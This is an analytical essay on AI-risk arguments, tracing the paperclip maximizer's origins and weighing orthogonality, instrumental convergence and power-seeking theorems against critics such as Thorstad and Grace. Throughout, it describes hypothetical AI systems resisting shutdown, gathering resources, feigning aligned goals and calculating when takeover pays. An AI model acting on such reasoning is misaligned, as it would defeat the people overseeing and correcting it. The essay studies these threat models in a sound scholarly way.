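# Parables and Arguments in AI Risk: What the Paperclip Story Does and Does Not Show

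## What is the paperclip story, and what was it told to show?

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine, far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To do so, it turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips or the means of making them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both used the image in 2003, and it has become the best-known illustration of the claim that advanced AI could destroy humanity without any malice. People who worry about AI risk use it to teach, and those who don't often treat it as the thing they have to refute.

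In September 2026 a columnist in The Irish Times retold the story with a stationery company that tells its superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI uses all available matter, including living things, to make them. The columnist took the moral to be that "even trivial instructions to a superintelligent AI could result in apocalypse", but had not believed this ten years earlier and still did not.

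Defenders of the worry tend to answer that the story was never the argument. In March 2016, for example, Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a sceptic, a numbered list of statements and asked which ones he denied. One was that intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Another was that a machine need not hate people to harm them, and its example was a paperclip maximizer that treats human bodies as a supply of atoms. Caplan could agree that AIs are not "automatically nice" without having any opinion about paperclips, though he found the rest of the first statement too jargony to judge.

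The paperclip story is a parable, a short invented story that conveys a general point and whose details nobody claims are true or likely. The structural argument states that point as premises and a conclusion about capable, goal-directed systems. A scenario is a detailed account of how the future could unfold, with events dated or at least in order, which its writers offer for exploration or as a forecast. Readers were confusing these categories before paperclips entered the discussion. In 2002 a correspondent on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, objected to a future in which one AI controls all the hardware and enforces its rules absolutely. In his reply, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (2002), Yudkowsky complained that people had again confused this "Sysop Scenario" with the basic principles of Friendly AI, his name at the time for safe and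 benevolent AI.

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve another goal. The paperclip machine's final goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals are to get steel and electricity and to stay switched on. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. It is "outer" when the makers specified the wrong goal and "inner" when training produced a goal other than the one they specified.

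### Bostrom's versions

The earliest scholarly text, Bostrom's short conference paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), has very little story in it. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and lists ways in which it would differ from other inventions. One is that artificial minds need not have human motives, which Bostrom illustrates with two examples. He finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose supreme goal is to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt. He finds it equally possible that one could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and would resist any attempt to change it.

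Bostrom returned to paperclips three sections later, when he considered whether to speed up or delay development. He wrote that a well-meaning team of programmers might make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system and end up with a machine whose top goal is manufacturing paperclips, which then transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. His example does not involve a company ordering paperclips. He then described a failure he thought subtler, a world that we might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. He still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", arguing that it would probably come anyway and could help against other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology.

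Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the story to many more readers, and in this version the machine does have instructions to maximise paperclip production. He also considered an obvious fix, asking for exactly one million paperclips. He argued that this machine might not stop either, because it could always assign some probability to having "merely hallucinated making the million paperclips", or to having false memories.

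Suppose the outcome scores 1 if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. A machine that believes it has finished, with a remaining doubt of ε, expects a score of 1 − ε if it stops. If another count or a better sensor would reduce the doubt to ε′, it expects 1 − ε′ if it continues, which is higher however small ε was. The goal includes no penalty for using metal, energy or land, so there is nothing to weigh against the gain, and the checking can absorb resources indefinitely. This result depends on the missing penalty and on the machine maximising its expected score rather than settling for one that is good enough. If either assumption is dropped, the machine can stop. This version is therefore closer to an argument than the 2003 sentences were, and a critic can dispute each premise.

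### Who told it first

There is little evidence about who first chose paperclips. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians list about the kind of hostile AI he feared, which would have no admirable quality except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". A commenter on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, has posted the passage as Yudkowsky's "probable first mention". Bostrom's paper came out in a proceedings volume the same year, but authors usually finish such papers some time before publication, so the publication year doesn't establish who wrote first. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in the paper on friendliness as a top goal and on an experiment in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a human handler into releasing it, but he gave no citation for either of his sentences about paperclips.

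Yudkowsky has hedged his own claim to the thought experiment. When the podcaster Sam Harris asked him whether it originated with Bostrom, he answered, "As far as I know, it's me", and then added that it could still be Bostrom. He explained that somebody had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". The exchange is in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a transcript published by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The volunteers who edit LessWrong's wiki credited Bostrom in an older version of its *Paperclip maximizer* page. According to the edit history, they later credited conversations between the two men around 2003, and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

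The plot of the story is older than the paperclip version, whoever chose the paperclip. In 2001 a list member joked about a computer named HAL whose announced solution to AIDS, war and disease is to eliminate carbon-based bipeds. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Singurapture*, called this "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal" and pointed readers to a glossary entry on the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In the usual form of that example, a machine built to solve a famous problem about prime numbers converts all available matter into computers to work on it. Around 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already used Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water, as a warning about automatic machines.

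### Three lessons from one story

The lesson closest to the 2003 texts is that a very capable mind could have an arbitrary goal. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had been answering the sentiment that we have no business constraining things smarter than ourselves, because whatever they create will surely be worthwhile. He needed an outcome with no value even to someone as open-minded as possible about what might be valuable, and paperclips fit that need. Their dullness also helped, because readers bring hopes and fears to a story about a machine that cures cancer or wins wars. Read this way, the story conveys that such a mind is possible but leaves open how probable it is. It fits the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*.

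Keith Henson raised an early objection to this lesson on the SL4 mailing list in February 2004. He suggested that a machine that started to think about what paperclips are used for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and then reconsider sticking papers together at all and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Paperclips are an instrumental goal for Henson's machine, a way of keeping paper together, so it drops them when it finds a better way. The claim Henson was disputing concerned a machine for which paperclips are the final goal, one where "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Such a machine could learn everything about filing without finding a reason to make fewer paperclips.

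A later definition removes the temptation to ask what the clips are for. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry that he edited with others, described an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips, each counted for as many seconds as it lasts. If $T_i$ is the lifetime of paperclip $i$ in seconds, the agent picks the action $a$ with the largest

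$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i T_i \,\Big|\, a\Big].$$

To meet the definition, the agent only has to always choose, between two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to yield more paperclips. It does not need to be able to survey every possible action. The definition does not mention a factory, an owner or an order.

The columnist instead drew the lesson that a machine obeys an order too literally. This is the moral of the genie and the three wishes, and it describes outer misalignment, in which the system does what its makers specified, but they specified it badly. Other stories on the LessWrong wiki illustrate this better than the paperclip story does. An optimiser with the goal of eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporising all humans, and one that has to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, could reshape every human face. As a remedy, these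 stories suggest more careful wording, or a machine that can work out what the speaker meant.

Yudkowsky rejects this reading. In the MIRI transcript he said the story had been distorted as people passed it on, and compared the result to a Hollywood plot that needs somebody to be stupid for there to be a conflict. He said the first general AI will come out of a research lab devoted to building it, and the people there are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He is right that no such order appears in the 2003 texts. But Bostrom's own writing also encouraged people to see the AI as a genie. He ended his 2003 discussion of these failures by advising care about what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it", and his 2014 book describes a machine that has been given instructions.

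Yudkowsky says he meant that training yields a goal nobody chose. He told Harris that it is technically difficult to get an AI to have a particular set of goals, keep them and act on them in the real world, so the system ends up doing something random. He says the original worry was about "a randomly rolled utility function" (a utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score) whose highest score happens to go to a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. The shape is tiny because, if each object of the right kind earns a point, smaller objects earn more points from a fixed amount of matter. This failure is inner misalignment, and wording the goal carefully does not prevent it, because the system never took on the goal described.

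Yudkowsky's later account, in which the AI ends up with a goal nobody chose, is probably a fair report of what he feared, but a much weaker report of what his words conveyed to a reader in 2003. The March 2003 passage doesn't mention molecular shapes or a training process. It goes on to say that the goal seems "stupid" to us only because we judge it with our full moral architecture, which is the lesson about arbitrary goals. Other messages in the same discussion may have said more, and Yudkowsky is the best witness to his own worries, but the distinction between inner and outer alignment entered common use more than fifteen years later. Bostrom's sentence about programmers doesn't settle the matter either, since a "big mistake" in designing a goal system could be a wrong specification or a failed attempt to instil the right one.

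### From paperclips to squiggles

By April 2023 the wiki's editors had tried to correct the misreading by renaming the entry. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes a machine that fills the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Nobody would order squiggles, so the story no longer needs a stationery company. The editors added a historical note saying that many people had taken the story to be about an AI with specific instructions to manufacture paperclips, and so about outer alignment, whereas the intended lesson concerned inner alignment. The editors first stated this intention as fact, but one of them later reworded the note to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it.

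LessWrong editors did not update the rest of the entry to match. Further down, they still explain that the idea arose to illustrate the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones. That explanation does not mention training, and the safety advice keeps the older wording about programming a machine with human values.

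Some contributors objected to the renaming itself. One wrote on LessWrong that it might spread awareness of squiggles but that "epistemically this makes no sense". This contributor argued that the names refer to different ideas, because the literal paperclip maximizer, as people usually understand it, is not an example of a squiggle maximizer, and that their common origin is "just etymology". Another agreed, saying that nobody believes events will go exactly as in the old story but that it is a good one for newcomers. This contributor took squiggles to be a theory about what an AI would actually do after killing everyone, and asked, "Where is that case made?" A third asked whether every superintelligence with inner misalignment is supposed to be a squiggle maximizer, or whether squiggles are only one kind of result.

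The contributor who asked for the case had noticed a drawback of the new name. The old name made it obvious that nobody has to defend paperclips as a prediction. "Molecular squiggle" sounds like a technical finding, so readers may reasonably ask for evidence that training leads to squiggles. The argument about why the objects would be small doesn't supply that evidence, because it assumes a goal that scores objects by number and doesn't show that training tends to produce such goals. An April 2026 copy of the entry still used the new name, while the separate entry with the formal definition has kept the title "Paperclip maximizer".

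## What is the argument once the story is removed?

The structural argument has five premises, and none of them mentions paperclips, squiggles or any other particular goal:

1. People will build AI systems that far outperform humans at science, engineering, strategy and the other skills that give humans control of the world.
2. These systems will pursue goals. They will steer events towards particular outcomes and find ways round obstacles.
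3. Their goals may differ from the goals their makers meant them to have.
4. For most goals, more resources and continued operation make success more likely.
5. Humans could not correct or stop a system that outmatches them.

If all of this holds, a system with the wrong goal could take resources and control away from humans, who would have no way of getting them back.

The premises need different kinds of support. That goals may differ from ours is a conceptual claim about which minds are possible, and philosophers debate it without running experiments. That most goals favour the same means is partly a mathematical claim. Researchers have proved theorems about it for small, simplified worlds, but whether those theorems describe a real system is an empirical question. It is also an empirical question whether people will build such systems, whether the systems will pursue goals, and whether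 humans could regain control. Because the premise about goals is only that they may differ from ours, the conclusion is only that a disaster is possible. To conclude that a disaster is probable, one would have to defend the stronger premise that goals probably will differ.

Other writers divide the argument into different premises. AI Impacts, a research group, explicitly assumes that nobody takes special action to reduce the risk. It assumes this, without predicting it, because the argument is meant to help people decide whether to act. Replying that engineers will take precautions therefore doesn't show that a premise is false. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a version with six steps and a date, 2070. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out this version in order to criticise it. Carlsmith's claims include that there will be strong incentives to build powerful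 AI agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.

### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

The premise that an AI's goals may differ from ours rests on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, instrumental reasoning, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

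Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the word "intelligence" does not keep this meaning throughout the argument. They reconstruct the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true on a charitable reading. But when advocates explain why superintelligence would escape control, they describe general intelligence, a mind like ours with more of every ability. When they explain why it could have any goal, they describe skill at reaching goals that someone else has set. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

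Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both places. They first try the general kind. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and somebody brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an intellect far beyond ours couldn't do the same, so on this reading they doubt the orthogonality thesis. They then try the instrumental kind. Programs that play Go already have superhuman skill of this sort and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A Go program becomes dangerous only if it can work out that it cannot win once somebody turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a program able to think of such things should also be able to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary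 to allow it the dangerous thoughts but not the others.

One reply is that a system can have that thought without being motivated by it. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a system can have and doesn't limit what it can believe about ethics. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) similarly points out that an AI can pass its developers' ethics test without having human values. A system also needs a standard for judging its own goals. If it ranks every action by its effect on the chance of winning at Go, it will rank "stop caring about Go" by that standard too, and place it near the bottom.

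Müller and Cannon anticipate this and consider two assumptions that could support it. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. They answer that advocates would have to state and justify this openly, and that "risk" would then mean only a risk by the advocate's own standards. The second is that a system could have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that this raises hard questions, including whether a superintelligent AI with no motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But the advocate needs only a system with a strong motivation to win at Go and none to be good, and Müller and Cannon don't show that such a system is impossible.

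It also helps to avoid the disputed word "intelligence". The five premises above refer instead to goals and to outperforming humans at science and strategy. One system can have both the broad competence and the fixed goal unless the competence forces the goal to change, so the argument is no longer invalid for the reason that Müller and Cannon give. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about whether broad competence tends to push goals towards human ethics. Even if a system did reflect on its goals, the result might not be reassuring. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept them.

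Their objection exposes a limit of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, and it leaves open how common each one is. It would still be true if the methods that make a system broadly competent usually gave it roughly human values too. Müller and Cannon conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They add that they could well be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could still do significant damage.

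### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. The usual list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Somebody might expect this without assuming that machines fear death or enjoy power.

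Suppose a machine can switch off or stay on. Switching off leads to one end state, where it remains forever. Staying on leads to a junction, from which it can move to any of three end states, A, B and C, and remain there. Its goal assigns a reward to each state. The machine maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the reward of the state where it ends up counts. It will stay on if the highest of $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ is greater than $r_{\text{off}}$.

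Now suppose that somebody who knows nothing about the machine's goal draws the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, for instance evenly between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero. Since all four numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the reward for being off is the largest one time in four:

$$P(\text{staying on is optimal}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

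If the machine can reach $n$ end states by staying on, the probability that it stays on is $n/(n+1)$, whatever the shape of the distribution. A machine with 99 such end states would therefore stay on for 99 per cent of goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published in conference proceedings in 2021) proves something more general. It uses Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, a reward for each state, and actions that move an agent between states, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The proof does not require goals to be drawn at random. Suppose a machine's goal gives a reward of 4 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. A machine with this goal switches off. But there are 24 ways of arranging those four numbers over the four end states. The 4 stays with "off" in six of them and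 moves to A, B or C in the other eighteen. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, for any goal, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action as oppose it.

The proof by Turner and colleagues pairs goals. Any goal that makes switching off optimal can be turned into one that makes staying on optimal by swapping its reward for "off" with its reward for A, an outcome the agent reaches by staying on. Two different goals never become the same goal after the swap, so the goals that favour switching off can't outnumber those that favour staying on. Under some further conditions, the same argument works whenever the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Turner and colleagues conclude that perfectly patient agents tend not to end up in any given end state, and designers often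 represent shutdown as such a state. They apply this to Pac-Man by keeping the maze and ghosts but varying the scoring rule. Most scoring rules, though few resemble the real one, make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, because a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes and a dead player has only one.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their notation, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward an agent with reward function $R$ can collect from state $s$ onwards, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before. The power of a state is an average of this over goals drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

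$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward of the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. In the example, with rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, because an agent there can choose the end state that best suits its goal.

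Turner and colleagues prove their theorems only for agents that act optimally in finite models. They note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking behaviour tends to disempower other agents. The worked example has no other agents, so it shows a machine preventing its own shutdown but not taking anything from anybody.

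### The figure depends on where the goals come from

The 3/4 figure comes from drawing the rewards independently from one distribution, which amounts to assuming that nobody has made any outcome more attractive than another. If the rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and the designers then add 0.5 to the reward for switching off, switching off is the best option about 73 per cent of the time. The 3/4 figure can also be too low. Many useful goals, such as delivering parcels, earn nothing once the machine is off, and for a machine with one of those goals, staying on is always better.

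The machine's patience also matters. A machine that cares only about the next moment compares the reward for "off" with the reward for the junction, and is equally likely to prefer either. The way the modeller divides the world into states matters too. Thorstad shows this by changing Turner and colleagues' example. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can move about freely, counting sheep or doing something equally harmless, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

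| Set-up | Chance that staying on is optimal |
|---|---|
| Four independent draws from one distribution | 75% |
| The same, with 0.5 added to the reward for "off" (draws between 0 and 1) | about 27% |
| No reward for "off", some reward for each other end state | 100% |
| A machine that cares only about the next moment | 50% |
| Ten separate Dreamland states in place of "off" | 3 in 13, about 23% |

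Thorstad thinks Dreamland leaves the theorem's users with an awkward choice. They can accept the result, in which case engineers can easily fix the problem by telling their machines about Dreamland. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. He has some sympathy with the objection, but it gives up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting the machine to avoid shutdown. An advocate could answer that the futures open to a working machine differ in ways that goals are sensitive to, while the dream states don't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about goals that the theorem does not establish.

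Nobody who trains an AI system picks its goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting rearrangements weights them all equally, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added to the options, the great majority of rearrangements favour crime. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and capacity to learn, not from a random shuffle.

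He is right that a count of goals is not a probability. But he also claims that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Even if the system reached that conclusion, it would act accordingly only if learning what is right also led it to pursue what is right, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis refuse to assume.

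Turner's later work loosened one condition and stated another. With Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he extended the result beyond optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, whose choices somebody can redirect towards other outcomes by changing a parameter. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that the prediction holds for trained systems "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, but the resulting system need not pursue the score. MIRI claims that AIs trained this way won't end up pursuing the objectives of their training. If MIRI is right, Turner's condition fails in the case that worries MIRI. An advocate can still apply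 the theorem to whatever goal the system does end up with, but then needs a separate account of which goals training produces.

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are chosen at random, and asks what follows in standard decision theory. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom conjectured, towards preserving its own desires. It is also biased towards actions that keep more choices open later, because more plans begin with those actions. These biases can conflict, since plans for gaining power are more numerous but also tend to be less predictable. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a particular decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close options off, for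 example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with a bias towards keeping one's desires, since an agent can lean towards something that rationality doesn't demand.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

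The premise is only that resources and continued operation make success more likely. Bostrom states this and, in the same sentence, adds that agents are therefore likely to pursue such things. Thorstad separates these claims and adds a third. The first is that power is useful for a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue it, and the third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on the third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His example is money, which would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

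*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends the argument, grants that instrumental convergence alone isn't sufficient. The convergence has to be "catastrophic", meaning that a wide variety of ends imply strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. Thorstad's complaint about Turner and colleagues follows from this requirement. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to explain why humans couldn't easily turn off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives little reason to think that a system would try to do so.

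A rough calculation shows what the extra step involves. Let $v$ be the share of the best possible result that a system expects if it works within human rules. Suppose that seizing control would give it the whole of that result with probability $q$, and nothing if the attempt failed. Then the attempt pays only if

$$q > v.$$

If the system can get 95 per cent of what it aims for by cooperating, a takeover makes sense only if its chance of winning is better than 95 per cent. If its goal has no upper limit, the best possible result would use every star in reach. Cooperation would then get it only a tiny share, $v$, of that result, and a very small chance of winning would be enough. The calculation leaves out any value the system places on humans, which would raise the required chance further. The paperclip maximizer has a goal without a limit and places no value on humans, so its case is about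 as favourable to the conclusion as a case can be.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the same point about ordinary goals. She wants some good romance, and control of the universe would probably help a little if it took no effort to get. But taking over the universe would be so difficult and take so many resources that it would be a laughable way to find a partner. Takeover must be easier for a powerful AI system than for her, but she asks whether it is so much easier that it goes from ridiculous to "obviously always the best move". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible result formally. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that agents with different goals converge on pursuing power, but thinks it may not predict much, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing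 its goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which corresponds to a high $q$ in the calculation.

Sharadin would object to an earlier step. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the main accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports a dangerous form of convergence.

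### From "this could happen" to "this is likely"

None of this refutes the possibility claim. There could be a system with an unlimited goal, no concern for humans and a good chance of winning. Whether such a system is likely depends on the empirical premises, and the best recent case for them by advocates is MIRI's *The Problem*. Grace's list of gaps was published three years earlier but corresponds closely to it. She uses "gap" for a place where the argument as usually given doesn't reach its conclusion, and she allows that somebody may be able to fill it.

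MIRI expects superintelligent AI to pursue goals because it considers solving problems over a long period "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". It compares such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. MIRI's argument requires only that the system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, not that it has desires or feelings. Anything that would prevent the outcome then counts as an obstacle, including a human who wants to switch the system off or give it a different goal.

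Grace replies that "goal-directed" covers very different things. At one extreme is an agent that maximises a single score over everything that happens, and most goals do become deadly in such an agent. But a system might also reliably tidy a house using a vast number of if-then responses, without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Buyers might prefer systems nearer to the second kind, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Her picture of demand for tools that merely transform inputs is now dated. MIRI points out that the leading companies are explicitly trying to make their models goal-oriented, and that OpenAI's o1 model was more tenacious than its predecessors. However, tenacity within a task is still some way from maximising a score over the whole future, and her distinction between the two still holds.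 So does her point that an agent that cares only about this week's results has no reason to spend years gathering power.

MIRI's main reason for thinking the goals would be wrong is inner misalignment. Developers grow these systems by training and cannot inspect or choose the goals that result. MIRI expects training to instil unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal, and argues for this by comparison with human evolution. Like Yudkowsky, it considers the careless-wish story unrealistic for now. It then compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. MIRI is right that ignorance about the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. But the lottery comparison, like the 3/4, is a count of goals. It gives a probability only if training picks goals in roughly the way a lottery picks tickets.

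Grace doubts that an AI's values must match a single exact target. Humans differ from one another in their values, so there is a region of acceptable values, and an AI need only land inside it. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but a system trained on many faces almost never leaves out the nose. Thorstad adds that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued human tea-drinking slightly too highly would be misaligned but would not kill anyone. He also asked GPT-4o, which he called far from the best chatbot available, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused, giving the right moral reasons.

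The chatbot's answer shows that it could state the reasons. MIRI argues that such answers don't reveal what a system would do with a real chance of taking over, since a capable system with bad goals would also behave well until it had one. Grace's view is closer to MIRI's than it looks. She says her optimism about small errors fails if training produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its makers' goals, because its real goals could then be almost anything. Much of the disagreement about wrong goals therefore depends on how often training produces such systems.

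MIRI argues that humans couldn't stop such a system because it would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working round the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI grants that experiments take time however fast the scientists think, but expects a fast thinker to find ways to need fewer of them. Grace objects that humans did not come to dominate the planet through individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the modern person inherits what millions of others worked out. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and one somewhat superhuman mind would not have finished it in an afternoon. An AI system might also lack money, legal rights and trust,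 and it would compete against humans who have AI tools of their own.

These objections apply mainly to a sudden takeover by one system slightly better than a human, and much less to MIRI's nation of scientists, which is a society rather than an individual. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and that in the long run they might take power. But humans could use the time before then to notice and correct problems. In the comments under *The problem* on LessWrong, one participant disputed MIRI's statement that AI vastly outstrips humans at a skill almost as soon as it can perform that skill at all. Somebody offered a weaker version, in which humans can no longer compete "within just a handful of years". The reply was that this rewrite "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover", because during those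 years AI systems would be about as good as humans at broad skills, not far better.

Grace's objection to the argument as a whole is that most of it still holds if "AI system" is replaced with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, accumulate resources, and can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. An advocate will answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that corporations don't outmatch humanity. Grace responds that the argument should then include these differences. The five-premise version does, by claiming that humans couldn't correct a system that outmatches them, but it then depends heavily on a premise that neither the orthogonality thesis nor any theorem supports.

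MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments take aggressive action soon. Grace concluded in 2022 that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. An estimate as high as MIRI's is justified only if training almost always fails to produce acceptable values. MIRI argues for this from a count of possible goals, an analogy with evolution, and its judgement that present methods cannot instil goals reliably.

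## How can one tell whether a story illustrates an argument or carries it?

The five premises don't mention paperclips, but their defenders still use comparisons, as MIRI does with human evolution and lottery tickets. A comparison may only make a point easier to grasp, or the conclusion may have no support without it. Readers can't tell which from how vivid the comparison is, since weak evidence can be as memorable as a good illustration. Philosophers have had the same difficulty with thought experiments, the imaginary cases that they and physicists use to draw conclusions without a laboratory.

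### Do thought experiments do anything that arguments can't?

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, thinks the story in a thought experiment doesn't carry the argument. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* (2004) he assumes that pure thought can't create knowledge of the world and can only transform what we already have. A thought experiment can therefore teach us about the world only if knowledge of the world goes into it, openly or tacitly, and if its steps preserve the truth of that knowledge, or at least are likely to. Arguments do this, and Norton knows of nothing else that does. He concludes that thought experiments are "disguised, picturesque arguments" whose particulars are "irrelevant to the generality of the conclusion". His elimination thesis says that scientists could drop all their thought experiments and lose no power to prove anything, although the replacement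 arguments might be harder to follow.

Galileo's argument against Aristotle's theory that heavier bodies fall faster is a good test case. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannon ball. The slower musket ball should hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannon ball alone. But the pair weighs more than the cannon ball, so it should also fall faster, which is a contradiction. If Norton is right, the cannon ball and the musket ball are inessential, and one could write "join any two bodies of unequal weight" and reach the same contradiction.

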